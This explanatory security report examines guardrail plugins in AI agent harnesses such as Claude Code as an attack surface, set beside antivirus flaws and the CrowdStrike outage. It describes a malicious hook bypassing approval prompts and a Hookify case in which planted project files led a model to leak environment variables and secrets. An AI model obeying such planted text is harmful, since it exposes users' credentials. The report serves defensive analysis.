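# Guardrail Plugins in AI Agent Tools as an Attack Surface

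## What guardrail plugins do in an agent harness, and what they are allowed to do

A guardrail plugin is an add-on for an AI agent that watches what the agent does and warns about, or blocks, actions that look dangerous. Programmers install these plugins because agents now edit files, run commands and contact servers on their users' machines, often without anyone checking each step. The plugin has to see much of what the agent sees, and it usually runs with the full permissions of the person who installed it. A flaw in the plugin, or an attacker who takes over its publisher's account, can therefore do more harm than the mistake the plugin was meant to catch. Other monitors (components that watch another program for danger) carry the same risk, including antivirus engines, browser extensions and the endpoint agents that companies install on staff computers.

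An agent harness is an ordinary program that runs a language model in a loop and carries out the agent's actions. It sends the model the conversation so far, executes the tool calls in the model's output, and returns the results for the model to use in its next step. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is a harness for programming work. Other harnesses include GitHub Copilot CLI, LangChain's Deep Agents Code and OpenClaw. A guardrail is a check that inspects an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls and can warn about or block them. A guardrail plugin is an installable package of such checks.

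### One tool call, from request to result

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to tidy a project and the model decides to delete a temporary build directory. The model cannot delete anything itself, so it returns a structured request that names the tool that runs shell commands and gives the text of the command. Before carrying out the request, the harness checks for hooks. A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a set point, such as before each tool call.

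Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes a nearly identical case. The harness raises an event, PreToolUse, and compares the tool's name with a filter in the hook's configuration. A second condition can limit the hook to deletion commands, so the harness doesn't start a process for every harmless call. If both match, the harness starts the hook's script and passes it the tool name and the full command. The script searches the command for a forced deletion of a whole directory, finds one, and returns a decision to deny the call, with a reason. The harness then blocks the call and shows the model the reason. If the script finds nothing, it exits without output, which doesn't approve the call but sends it on to the normal permission step.

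The permission step depends on the user's settings. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic, Claude Code starts with read-only permissions and asks before it edits files or runs commands that can modify the system. Once the call has permission, the harness executes it. If the call succeeds, a second event, PostToolUse, fires. Hooks attached to this event can examine the outcome, for example by running a style checker on a file the model has just edited. These hooks run too late to prevent the action, but they can add a warning to what the model reads next. The result goes back to the model and the loop starts again.

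Crosley points out in *Claude Code Hooks Explained* that PreToolUse hooks run before any check of the permission mode, so a hook's denial holds even when the user has switched permission prompts off. A hook's "allow" cannot override a deny rule in the settings, and Crosley concludes that hooks can tighten policy but never weaken it. That conclusion is right about deny rules but seems too strong for permission prompts. In the Claude Code changelog for October 30, Anthropic (2026) records that in one kind of cloud session a hook's "allow" for certain tools "now counts as no answer", which implies that it used to count as one. The software company Red Hat also cites a demonstration by PromptArmor researchers in which a malicious hook bypassed the human approval prompt.

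When a hook breaks, it can either fail open, which lets the action through, or fail closed, which blocks it. On November 3, 2026, Anthropic added an option to its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, that makes a failed hook callback block the action "instead of letting it run". Without that option, callbacks in the SDK appear to fail open.

### What a plugin contains and whose permissions it has

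In Claude Code a plugin is a directory of components. Anthropic's *Plugins reference* covers the main kinds:

- hooks;
- skills, which are Markdown files of instructions for the model, and commands, which are simpler files of the same sort that a user can start by name;
- subagents, which are helper agents with their own instructions;
- tool servers, which offer the model extra tools through a standard interface, the Model Context Protocol (MCP);
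- background watchers, which run a shell command for the whole session and pass each line of its output to the model. (Anthropic's own name for these is "monitors".)

A plugin's tool servers start automatically once the user enables the plugin. Its background watchers run outside any sandbox, at the same level of trust as hooks. Anthropic does not let a plugin's subagents bring their own hooks, tool servers or permission mode. A newer type of plugin, the mod, registers functions that Claude Code calls inside its own process. According to Anthropic, since November 9, 2026, a mod's own tool calls do not trigger a permission prompt even where the user's rules require one, although deny rules and organization policy still apply.

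Users get plugins through marketplaces. A marketplace is a catalogue file, usually in a Git repository, that lists plugins and where to fetch each one. Claude Code registers Anthropic's official marketplace the first time someone starts an interactive terminal session, and users can add others by naming their source. According to Anthropic, the user opens a plugin's details, reads a list of the hooks, skills and servers it will install, and chooses whether to enable it everywhere or in one project. For a local or custom marketplace, the user may instead see a note that Claude Code will discover the components at installation. The harness then normally copies the plugin into a cache on the user's machine and loads it from there.

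Once installed, the plugin has the user's permissions. Anthropic warns that plugins "can execute arbitrary code on your machine with your user privileges" and that it cannot verify that they work as intended. The rules that limit a hook's "allow" apply only to the decision the hook returns to the harness. They don't restrict the hook's script, which is an ordinary program and can open a file without going through the harness. An August 2026 Red Hat guide by Benjamin Kapner gives the example of a hook that runs at the start of every session, before any interaction, and can read cloud credentials from the user's environment. The user agrees only to the installation. After that, a skill can invoke a command, the command can call a script, and the script can contact a tool server, all without the user's separate consent to any of these steps.

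Deep Agents Code also installs plugins from marketplaces, which can be Git repositories, downloaded catalogue files or local directories, according to LangChain. OpenClaw's maintainers typically close reports that only show a malicious plugin executing privileged actions, without changing any code, according to a change to their security policy titled *docs(security): clarify trusted plugin boundary*. This approach treats an installed plugin as part of the trusted system, and the user's defence is to choose plugins well.

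### The security-guidance plugin

Anthropic announced its own guardrail plugin, security-guidance, on May 26, 2026. The plugin looks for common vulnerabilities in the code Claude writes and has Claude fix them in the same session. The Tech Outlook's *Claude Code Gets New Security Guidance Plugin to Identify and Fix Vulnerabilities* reproduces the announcement post, and Anthropic's *Catch security issues as Claude writes code* describes three points at which the plugin works.

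After each file edit, the plugin checks the new content for a list of risky patterns, such as functions that execute text as code. It also flags changes to GitHub workflow files, which can grant permissions over a whole repository. This step uses no model. When Claude finishes a turn, the plugin sends everything that changed in the project, up to 30 files, to a separate Claude review, which can find problems that pattern matching misses, such as a way around an authorization check. If the review finds something, the harness prompts Claude again with the findings, at most three times in a row. When Claude commits or pushes code, a deeper review reads the surrounding files to decide whether a suspected flaw is real. This review runs at most 20 times an hour and does not cover commits that the user makes from their own shell. The reviewing model starts from the changes with a fresh context,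 so the instance that wrote the code does not review it.

None of the three steps blocks anything. They run after the edit or command, and Claude receives their findings as instructions to follow up. For hard enforcement, Anthropic recommends adding a hook that blocks the edit, or a check in the project's automated build. Its hooks guide includes an example script that compares each edit's target with a list of protected files, blocks any edit to those files, and gives Claude the reason.

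Anthropic says the plugin catches flaws before code reaches a pull request, where colleagues review changes, "reducing how much security review falls to human reviewers downstream". That is plausible, since flaws are easier to fix while the developer is still working on the code. But Anthropic cautions that the review model can miss issues, and it gives no detection rate or other measurement of the benefit to weigh against the risks of installing the plugin.

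The plugin needs a fair amount of access for this. Its hooks run when a session starts, when the user submits a prompt, after file edits, after commits and pushes, and at the end of every turn. On first use it also creates a Python environment on the user's machine and downloads the Agent SDK into it.

### Four sources of risk

Guardrail plugins attract attackers because they read hostile input, hold wide permissions, receive code from outside, and have users' trust by default. The security-guidance plugin has all four properties. This is not evidence of a flaw in it, because most of these properties are inherent to what guardrail plugins do.

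Reading hostile input enlarges a system's attack surface, which is the set of points where an attacker can feed input to the system or change it. For a plugin that reviews code, the attack surface includes every file it reads, among them files that strangers contributed to the project. The security-guidance plugin also loads extra review rules from the project's directory. Anthropic lets these rules add checks but not turn off the built-in ones, and a rule that says to ignore a class of vulnerability does not suppress findings of that class.

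Another plugin in Anthropic's official marketplace, Hookify, shows what happens without a limit of that kind. It read rule files from the project directory and passed their text into a channel that the model treats as trusted system messages. Pluto Security tested five planted files, written to look like ordinary project conventions, against Claude Opus 4.6. The model followed all five and leaked environment variables and local secrets. Anthropic closed the report as working as designed, on the ground that the security boundary is the dialog in which a user declares a directory trusted. This is a consistent position, but it asks one click to cover everything in the directory, whoever wrote it. (A project's settings files can define hooks directly, which has led to a separate group of flaws.)

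The wider a plugin's permissions, the more an attacker gains from a successful attack. Under the principle of least privilege, a component should hold only the permissions its task needs, so a hook that only matches patterns in an edited file would have no access to the network or the user's passwords. A confused deputy is a privileged program that an attacker tricks into using its permissions on the attacker's behalf. Hookify became one when it carried a stranger's text into a channel that the stranger could not write to.

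Plugins also change after installation. The update channel is the set of accounts, servers and client code through which new versions reach users. For security-guidance, it includes Anthropic's marketplace repository on GitHub, the accounts that can write to it, and the updater inside Claude Code. An attacker who takes control of an update channel can mount a supply-chain attack, which reaches users through software or updates they already trust. The exposure window is the time during which users could download the harmful version.

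A pin narrows this risk by fixing a dependency to one exact version, ideally by a hash of its contents. For example, a catalogue entry can give a plugin's full commit hash, which Git computes from a snapshot of the code and its history. Caches cause the opposite problem when a stale copy stays in use after it should have been replaced or withdrawn. A Claude Code session that began before a plugin's security fix arrived, for instance, keeps the old version until the user reloads plugins or starts a new session.

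Users trust plugins by default partly because of update settings and partly because of what the plugins show them. Anthropic lists automatic updates as on for most of its official marketplaces and off for third-party ones, including the community marketplace that it screens. The security-guidance plugin shows no message when a commit is clean. It also silently skips its model reviews outside a Git repository or when the session has no login to a model provider. Users therefore can't tell a check that found nothing from one that never ran unless they open the plugin's log.

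### Which plugins can carry a pin

Published accounts differ on whether Claude Code plugins can be pinned. Red Hat wrote in August 2026 that updates have "no version pinning, no content hash", and that anyone who reruns an installation gets whatever is on the default branch at the time. Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace* lists several kinds of pin, all optional, and which ones are available depends on where the plugin comes from.

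| Where the plugin comes from | What the catalogue entry can record | What that fixes |
|---|---|---|
| A Git repository, or a directory within one | A branch or tag, a commit hash, or both | The commit hash fixes the exact code and takes precedence over the branch or tag |
| A zip archive (Claude Code 2.1.224 or later) | A SHA-256 hash of the file | Claude Code refuses a file that does not match |
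| An npm package | A version or a range of versions | An exact version fixes the release number; the entry has no field for a hash |
| A directory in the marketplace's own repository | Nothing | Users get what the marketplace's repository holds |
| The output of a command on the user's machine (2.1.229 or later) | The command | Nothing in advance; Claude Code normally reruns the command once per session |

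Anthropic's documentation already listed the commit hash for Git sources before Red Hat's guide appeared, as an archived copy from February 18, 2026 shows. The *Claude Code Changelog* (2026) dates version pins for npm packages to release 2.1.51, later that month. Red Hat's statement is therefore wrong in general, but it is correct for plugins stored in the marketplace's own repository and for Git repositories whose catalogue entries leave the optional fields empty.

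The choice also belongs to the marketplace's owner, who writes the catalogue, rather than the person who installs the plugin. Anthropic says every entry in its community marketplace carries a commit hash. But users can tie the marketplace itself to a branch or tag, but not to a commit, so anyone who can write to that branch can replace the hashes in the catalogue. LangChain documents the same limit for marketplaces in Deep Agents Code. An installer described by GitHub Next accepts a commit hash for individual plugins in both Copilot CLI's and Claude Code's catalogue formats, under different field names.

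The word "version" may cause some of the confusion. Anthropic says that setting a plugin's version field "pins" the plugin, but the field holds a label that the publisher types in. Claude Code skips an update if its label matches the one it already has, so users keep their cached copy until the publisher changes the label. The label isn't tied to specific contents, and it doesn't protect against someone who has taken over the publisher's account, because they can change it too.

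The security-guidance plugin appears to have no pin. Its source code is in the official marketplace's repository, and the catalogue has no hash field for plugins it lists by their path in that repository. Automatic updates are on by default for that marketplace, so most users receive each new version automatically and rely on Anthropic's control over that one repository. Even when a catalogue records a hash, the pin protects users only if the harness checks the download against it, and that check failed in the Plugin4Shell case.

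## Antivirus engines with flaws: Symantec in 2016 and Microsoft Defender in 2026

Like guardrail plugins, antivirus engines process hostile input, have wide permissions, receive outside updates and are trusted by users. They have done so for much longer, and researchers have documented their flaws in far more detail. In June 2016, Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, published a set of critical flaws in Symantec and Norton antivirus products. Starting in April 2026, another researcher, at first under a pseudonym, published a series of exploits for Microsoft Defender, the antivirus built into Windows. Attackers have used at least three of them.

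### Why an engine has to open hostile files

An antivirus engine is the part of an antivirus product that inspects files. Malware can be hidden inside a compressed archive, an email attachment or a document macro. To find it, the engine needs a parser for each file format to work out the file's structure from the raw bytes and extract its contents.

Programs are harder to scan than documents. Ormandy (2016) gives the example of packers, tools that compress a program. A packed program looks different from the original, so the engine no longer recognizes it. Vendors write dedicated unpackers for the common packers and use emulation for the rest, running the program in a simulated computer. Ormandy describes both methods as hugely complicated and extremely hard to make safe. Project Zero had already written about flaws in such code from Comodo, ESET, Kaspersky, FireEye and others.

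An antivirus engine opens nearly every file that reaches the machine, often before the user does, and an attacker may have chosen every byte of that file. Most programs open only the files that their user picks, and they can give up on a damaged one. An antivirus engine has to examine strange or malformed files too, because attackers would hide malware in any kind of file it skipped.

Those bytes include fields that give the sizes of the file's parts. If a parser uses these sizes without checking them, it may copy more data into a block of memory than the block can hold and overwrite adjacent memory. An attacker who controls the excess data in such a buffer overflow can often make the program run the attacker's instructions with the program's permissions. A photo viewer has the user's permissions, but an antivirus engine usually runs as SYSTEM on Windows or as root on Linux and macOS because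 it has to read and remove any user's files. Those accounts have almost complete control of the computer, so a mistake in one parser can give an attacker that control.

### Symantec's shared engine

Ormandy wrote that the Symantec flaws "are as bad as it gets". They affected the default configuration and required no action from the user. Symantec's software fed files to the engine through a filter driver, a component that intercepts all reading and writing of data on the computer, so an email with a malicious attachment was enough to trigger the flaw even if the recipient never opened it. Ormandy therefore called the flaws wormable, meaning that a malicious program could have spread from one machine to the next without human help, and warned that an attacker could easily take over a company's whole fleet of computers.

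On Windows, Symantec ran its unpackers in the kernel, the core of the operating system that enforces limits on all other programs. Its unpacker for ASPack, a commercial packer, had a buffer overflow (CVE-2016-2208; CVE numbers are public identifiers for software flaws). The overflow corrupted kernel memory on Windows, and ordinary permission checks do not apply in the kernel. It also let an attacker control a process running as root on Linux and macOS.

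Another overflow was in the code that reads PowerPoint files. The engine used the faulty routine only in its most aggressive scanning mode, which was not the default. But the default setting added tests during a scan, and some files triggered the aggressive mode even if an administrator hadn't changed the setting. Adding tests this way is a sensible way to catch malware, but it also exposes more of the engine's code to the most suspicious files.

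US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, listed eight flaws in its July 5 alert, *Symantec and Norton Security Products Contain Critical Vulnerabilities* (2016). Seven are in code that unpacks or decodes file formats, including four kinds of archive, and the eighth is in code that modifies email messages. All eight are memory errors or missing checks that can lead to them.

The flaws affected so many products because Symantec used one core engine for its entire range. Hackett (2016), in *Google Found Disastrous Symantec and Norton Vulnerabilities*, counted 17 Symantec enterprise products and eight Norton consumer and small-business products, while US-CERT counted 24 in all. A single engine is cheaper to maintain than 25 and needs only one repair, but it gave mail servers, file servers and home computers the same weaknesses.

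Some of those weaknesses were old. Symantec's library for taking files apart, which it called the decomposer, contained code derived from open-source projects for reading archives. Ormandy found that Symantec had not updated this code in at least seven years. Dozens of publicly known flaws in the original projects affected Symantec's products, and some had public exploits. Symantec confirmed that it had fallen behind on updates.

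According to Duo's *That Big Symantec Antivirus Bug*, Symantec acknowledged the decomposer flaw in an advisory on June 28, 2016, and released patches under two advisories. Ormandy thanked Symantec's security team for resolving the bugs quickly. Some products could not update themselves, so administrators had to act. US-CERT knew of no attacks that used the flaws but thought the flaws might become a popular target.

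### BlueHammer, RedSun and UnDefend

Microsoft (2026) states that Defender runs on all supported versions of Windows. It has two main parts. The Malware Protection Engine scans files, detects malware and cleans it up. The Antimalware Platform is the set of programs and kernel drivers around the engine. Microsoft typically updates each part once a month, and the malware definitions, which the engine uses to recognize malware, three times a day.

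On April 3 and 15, 2026, a researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse released exploit code for three Defender flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft Defender vulnerabilities exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-41091, CVE-2026-45498)*. All three were zero-days, meaning no fix existed when the exploit code came out. The same researcher's later exploits led Microsoft to publish advisories for two more flaws, RoguePlanet and ShieldBreak. The table uses Microsoft's own severity scores on the standard ten-point CVSS scale.

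| Flaw | Class | Exploit public | Fixed | Score | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueHammer (CVE-2026-33825) | Access control too coarse | April 3 | April 14 | 7.8 | Yes |
| RedSun (CVE-2026-41091) | Link following | April 15 | May 19 | 7.8 | Yes |
| UnDefend (CVE-2026-45498) | Uncontrolled resource consumption | By April 15 | May 19 | 4.0 | Yes |
| RoguePlanet (CVE-2026-50656) | Link following | By June 10 | July 8 | 7.8 | None recorded by Microsoft |
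| ShieldBreak (CVE-2026-69414) | Improper access control | By August 14 | September 3 | 7.8 | None recorded by Microsoft |

BlueHammer let someone with an ordinary account on a computer gain SYSTEM privileges. Microsoft probably knew about the flaw before the exploit appeared. The CVE Program's official entry, *Microsoft Defender Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026), shows that Microsoft reserved the flaw's CVE identifier on March 24, and Help Net Security notes that two other researchers, Zen Dodd and Yuanpei Xu, were credited with reporting the flaw.

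The RedSun exploit was published one day after the BlueHammer fix and also gave SYSTEM privileges. Expert Insights' *Microsoft Defender Zero-Day Exploits Cloud Restore To Grant SYSTEM Privileges* (2026) reported at the time that it worked on Windows 10, Windows 11 and recent versions of Windows Server, including machines with the April updates. The flaw is classed as link following, in which a program opens a file by name without properly checking whether the name is a link to another file. The CVE Program's entry for RedSun gives a reservation date of April 16, the day after the exploit was published. The fix came 34 days after publication, compared with 11 days for BlueHammer.

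UnDefend keeps Defender from updating its malware definitions, so the engine can miss newer malware. It gives an attacker no new privileges. Microsoft scored the flaw 4.0 and rated it "Low", while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it 7.5, or "High", according to a copy of its record at GCVE (2026). Microsoft assumed a local attack with a small effect on availability, and NVD assumed a network attack with a large effect. Microsoft is in a better position to know how an attacker reaches the flaw, but its score for the effect seems too low. When malware protection stops working, most of the damage comes from what gets in afterwards, which the severity scale doesn't capture well.

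Help Net Security reports that incident responders at the security company Huntress saw an attacker use all three exploits. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added BlueHammer to its catalogue of exploited flaws in late April. It added RedSun and UnDefend on May 20 and, according to SecurityWeek, urged federal agencies to patch both by June 3, whatever their scores. Microsoft marked those two as exploited when it published their advisories. Its BlueHammer advisory, last revised on April 30, still had "No" in the field for exploitation, so a company that relied on Microsoft's page alone would have underestimated the danger.

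All three exploits work only if the attacker can already run code on the computer. They are useful as a second step, for example after a stolen password or a malicious download has given the attacker an ordinary account. Microsoft confirms that computers with Defender switched off are not exploitable, even though the vulnerable files remain on the disk. Microsoft delivers the fixes through Defender's automatic updates, so most users did not have to do anything. Some organizations hold updates back for testing, which delays the protection when the update is a security fix.

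### RoguePlanet and the exploits after it

Constantin (2026) reports in *The researcher Microsoft threatened just dropped a seventh Windows zero-day* that RoguePlanet became public hours after Microsoft's monthly June updates and gave SYSTEM access on fully patched machines. Microsoft acknowledged the flaw on June 16 and fixed it on July 8, in engine version 1.1.26060.3008. Microsoft puts RoguePlanet in the same class as RedSun. iTnews' *Microsoft fixes 'RoguePlanet' Defender zero-day as researcher finds new holes* also describes RoguePlanet as a race condition, a flaw that depends on the timing of two operations. These descriptions are compatible, since a program can check a file name correctly and still act on the wrong file if the link changes in between.

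Nightmare Eclipse responded to the RoguePlanet fix with a post about two more Defender problems, one of which fills up the disk. ShieldBreak followed in August. Malwarebytes' *ShieldBreak bypasses Microsoft's patch for earlier Defender flaw* (2026) describes it as a way around the RoguePlanet fix. Malwarebytes sells a competing antivirus product, but later events fit its main point that closing one path to a result can leave others open. Microsoft fixed ShieldBreak on September 3. A week later, Arghire's *New 'ShieldCrash' Zero-Day Exploit Targets Microsoft Defender* (2026) reported another exploit that gave full SYSTEM privileges on machines with the September patches. The researcher called the ShieldBreak fix incomplete.

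Later that month the researcher went public as Abdelhamid Naceri, a former employee of Microsoft Germany, and released another Defender exploit, according to *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity* (Kovacs, 2026). On November 13, *Nightmare Eclipse Drops Windows Zero-Day Exploit 'SignDrop'* (Arghire, 2026) described another zero-day exploit, which combines Defender with a Windows logging component to make the antimalware process create files for the attacker. RoguePlanet is fixed, but seven months after BlueHammer the same researcher was still finding ways to misuse Defender's privileged handling of files.

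### From reading files to acting on them

In the Symantec cases, the engine parsed a malicious file incorrectly, and the attacker's code could then run inside the engine. BlueHammer and RedSun instead exploit Defender's normal handling of suspicious files. Defender handles these files with SYSTEM permissions, and the attacker makes it a confused deputy by arranging for it to affect something that an ordinary user could not change. RedSun, for instance, exploits how Defender treats flagged files that carry a cloud-storage tag.

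The two kinds of flaw need different defences. To protect against parsing errors, a vendor can use a programming language that prevents most memory errors, keep the parser out of the kernel, or run it in a sandbox, which Defender supports. These measures are not enough to protect the part of the product that removes malware, because it must be able to delete and replace files anywhere on the machine. Its safety depends on checking, at the moment it acts, that the file is still the intended one and that the user is allowed to cause the change.

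An attacker could have exploited the Symantec flaws from anywhere by sending an email, while the Defender exploits work only for someone already on the machine. Yet only the Defender flaws are known to have been used in attacks. The way the flaws were disclosed probably explains much of this. Ormandy worked with Symantec and published when patches were available or on their way. Nightmare Eclipse released working exploits before patches were available, and attackers had more than a month to use RedSun before it was fixed. The known attacks are therefore not evidence that confused-deputy flaws are more dangerous than parsing errors.

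Even with its resources, Microsoft was still finding parsing errors in its engine ten years after Ormandy's post. The engine update that fixed RedSun also fixed CVE-2026-45584, a buffer overflow. According to *CVE-2026-45584* (2026) by INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, an attacker without an account could use it to run code over a network. INCIBE gives it a score of 8.1, higher than Microsoft's score for any flaw in the table. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. The version that fixed RoguePlanet also fixed another memory error, an integer overflow listed in the CVE Program's *Microsoft Defender Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*.

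UnDefend, which belongs to neither group, interferes with updates and leaves the machine with outdated definitions. Any monitor that depends on frequent updates has this weakness to some degree, because an attacker who can't defeat the current version may be able to keep an old one in place.

The confused deputy is probably the closer precedent for guardrail plugins. Plugins are usually scripts in languages such as Python, which manage memory automatically and so avoid most buffer overflows, but a plugin can still act on the wrong file or pass on the wrong text. Hookify, for example, passed planted text into a trusted channel. A hook that only returns "deny" gives an attacker little to redirect, but one that quarantines files, rewrites code or reverts changes is more like Defender's clean-up work, though it runs with the user's permissions rather than SYSTEM's.

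### The dispute over net harm

Ormandy advised network administrators to consider his findings when deciding whether to deploy antivirus software, because it is "a significant tradeoff in terms of increasing attack surface", but he did not tell people to remove it. Seven months later Robert O'Callahan (2017), a former developer at the browser maker Mozilla, advised people in *Disable Your Antivirus Software (Except Microsoft's)* not to buy antivirus software and to uninstall what they had. He saw negligible evidence that the major products from companies other than Microsoft improved security overall, and thought it more likely that they harmed it significantly.

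His argument has two parts. The first, based on the bugs in Project Zero's public listings, is that antivirus products opened many routes for attack and that their developers generally did not follow standard security practices. Symantec's seven-year-old library code strongly supports this, at least for one vendor.

The second part is about damage to other programs, which he had seen from inside Mozilla. Firefox's developers had introduced address space layout randomization (ASLR), which places a program's code at unpredictable locations in memory to make memory errors harder to exploit. Many antivirus vendors then undid this protection by loading their own libraries into Firefox with ASLR turned off. Antivirus software also blocked Firefox updates several times, which kept users from receiving important security fixes. O'Callahan credited Justin Schuh, a security engineer on Google's Chrome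 browser, for the broader point that invasive antivirus code makes it hard for browser makers to improve their own security. Developers spent a lot of time dealing with breakage when they could have been making real improvements.

O'Callahan said that browser makers rarely complained in public because they needed the antivirus vendors' cooperation to fix the breakage, and because users blamed the browser when it crashed. If he is right, the public record understates the problem, and readers have to rely heavily on the word of people in his position. Some support came from outside the browser companies. In BornCity's *Ex Mozilla developer* (2017), a Windows blogger who also moderated Microsoft's support forums reported seeing many cases in which third-party antivirus software blocked Windows upgrades and some cumulative updates. But people with working computers seldom write to support forums,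 so these cases can't show how common the problem was.

Defenders of the antivirus industry conceded part of this criticism. Pilz (2017), in *The Living Dead Anti-Virus*, accepted that the accusations were true of some vendors but called the advice to uninstall everything except Defender "terribly wrong". He drew on more than a decade in the security industry and had been director of testing at AV-TEST, an institute that compares antivirus products. Cluley, a security writer who had worked for antivirus companies, made a similar objection in *No, disabling your anti-virus software does not make security sense*, warning against giving up useful protection because of its flaws.

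The two sides relied on different kinds of evidence. A list of bugs shows what an attacker could do to a product, but not how often attackers do it, and US-CERT had seen no attacks on the Symantec flaws when it issued its alert. Laboratory tests like AV-TEST's measure how much malware a product catches, but leave out the flaws it introduces. To settle the question, someone would have to compare how often attackers break into similar computers with and without a given product, over a period long enough to include rare disasters.

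The likely answer also depends on the computer. O'Callahan allowed that third-party antivirus might help slightly on Windows 7 or XP, and he insisted that users keep their operating system up to date. On an old machine with many unpatched flaws, an extra scanner has more to catch and adds comparatively little to the attack surface. On a current system with a good built-in scanner, the extra scanner adds less benefit and about the same risk. His case for uninstalling is therefore strongest for well-maintained machines, and the objection that this is bad advice is most persuasive for people who don't maintain theirs.

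O'Callahan exempted Microsoft because he considered it "generally competent". That exemption looks too generous after 2026, when attackers exploited three Defender flaws and at least one of Microsoft's fixes left room for another exploit. These events don't show that other vendors' products are safer, because Defender is on every supported version of Windows, which makes it an unusually rewarding target, and one determined former employee disclosed most of the Defender flaws publicized that year. They are also unrelated to his complaint about products that interfere with browsers. A user who turned Defender off would avoid these flaws, but on a machine with no other antivirus software, nothing would then scan for the malware that gives an attacker an initial foothold.

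## Harmful updates from security vendors: CrowdStrike in 2024 and eScan in 2026

Monitors need frequent updates to recognize new attacks, so their vendors can change software on millions of machines within minutes, and a harmful update can spread just as fast. On July 19, 2024, the US security company CrowdStrike mistakenly sent its customers a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. On January 20, 2026, an attacker placed malware on an update server for eScan, an antivirus product from the Indian company MicroWorld Technologies, and eScan installed it on customers' computers. Both files arrived through the vendor's own update channel, without customers having to click on anything.

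### How a file of detection rules crashed Windows

CrowdStrike's Falcon is an endpoint agent. Its sensor, the part that runs on each machine, watches activity such as programs starting and files changing, and blocks what looks malicious. The sensor includes a filter driver in the Windows kernel, the same type of component that passed files to Symantec's antivirus engine.

New versions of CrowdStrike's sensor contain new code. Between versions, the company sends out small files of detection rules, which it calls Rapid Response Content, 10 to 12 times a day. The sensor's Content Interpreter reads the rules and compares them with activity on the machine.

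Each rule follows a template in the sensor that lists the fields the rule can test. In February 2024, sensor version 7.11 added a template for detecting attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mistake in this template, which listed 21 fields although the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

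For almost five months the mismatch did no harm, because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the interpreter never had to look up the missing value. CrowdStrike's automated tests, a fixed set of 12 cases, used a wildcard there too. So did the four rules that the company released in March and April. On July 19 the error finally surfaced:

1. CrowdStrike prepared two new rules for the template, and one of them had a specific pattern in the 21st field.
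2. The Content Validator, a program that checks rules before release, compared them with the template's definition. The definition listed 21 fields, so the rule passed.
3. Sensors downloaded the file and loaded the new rules.
4. When Windows next notified the driver of relevant activity, the interpreter tried to compare the 21st value with the pattern.
5. The list held only 20 values, and the interpreter did not check its length. It read the memory just past the end and treated what it found there as the address of a piece of text.
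6. That address was invalid. The attempt to read from it caused a memory fault in the kernel, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike had designed the interpreter to handle bad content without crashing, but ordinary error handling cannot catch this kind of kernel fault. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) uses crash reports to confirm the faulty read and notes that kernel code "cannot fail and restart like a normal user application". Outside the kernel, the same mistake would probably have stopped only the sensor.

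According to CrowdStrike's full analysis, the update file matched the template's definition, but the older sensor code, which had already been through the company's most thorough testing, did not. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024), published the same day, instead says that the sensor expected 20 fields and the update provided 21, which suggests that the file was malformed.

The company also reports that an outside review confirmed an attacker could not exploit the bug. The interpreter read memory it should not have, but unlike Symantec's unpackers, it did not overwrite any.

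The file was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). It affected Windows machines with sensor version 7.11 or later that received it during that time. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million machines were affected, less than one percent of all Windows machines. The disruption was much wider than that share suggests because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services, such as airlines, hospitals and banks.

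Withdrawing the file protected only the machines that had not yet received it. For the rest, Microsoft published instructions for manual repair and assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by July 29, ten days after the crash.

### Why the rules went to everyone at once

In a staged release, a vendor sends an update to a small group first, watches for problems, and then widens the group step by step. CrowdStrike already did this with new versions of the sensor, running them on its own computers, then giving them to early adopters, and then offering them to everyone. Customers could also keep some machines one or two versions behind.

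None of this applied to the rules. CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec* reports that before the outage, CrowdStrike sent them to all customers at once. Even a company that deliberately kept its most important servers two code versions behind received the new rules at the same time as everyone else.

One reason was speed, since Rapid Response Content is meant to react to new attacks without waiting for a new sensor. Another was how CrowdStrike classified the files. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, told a US House subcommittee in September 2024 that the company had not treated them as code "because they were strictly configuration information", according to the news site The Record. IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024) adds that the files did not get the same level of quality assurance as code.

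CrowdStrike also trusted its checks too much. In its preliminary review, CrowdStrike says it released the July rules because of a stress test in March, the validator's checks and the earlier successful releases. The stress test used only one test rule. The validator used the same wrong definition as the people who wrote the rules, so it could not have found the error. The four earlier releases were also weak evidence, because none of them used the 21st field.

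The Stack's *Fuzzing and staggering CrowdStrike post mortem suggests testing lessons learned* criticizes CrowdStrike for relying on a validator instead of testing how updates behaved on real machines. The full analysis supports this criticism. Testing the new file on one Windows computer with normal activity would very probably have crashed the computer. In his written testimony, Meyers (2024) said only that the sensor's rules engine had not "understood" the new configurations, which understates a kernel crash.

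Vendors have some reason to release rules quickly, because customers are exposed to a new attack until the rule for it arrives, but a staged release doesn't have to take long. This failure appeared as soon as Windows sent the next relevant notification, so releasing the update to a small group first would probably have revealed it within minutes.

### What CrowdStrike changed

The root cause analysis lists six findings, each with at least one fix.

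| What went wrong | What CrowdStrike changed | Status on August 6, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The template listed 21 fields, but the code supplied 20 values | The build tools now compare the two numbers | In use since July 27 |
| The interpreter read past the end of the list | The interpreter checks the list's length first, and the sensor supplies all 21 values | Fix for existing sensors due by August 9 |
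| Tests used only a wildcard in the 21st field | Tests now try a specific pattern in every field | Done |
| The validator assumed 21 values | The validator allows only a wildcard in the 21st field, with more checks to follow | Further checks due by August 19 |
| CrowdStrike did not test each new rule in the interpreter | Every new rule goes through testing | Done |
| Rules went to all customers at once | Staged release, with more control for customers | Done, with more controls planned |

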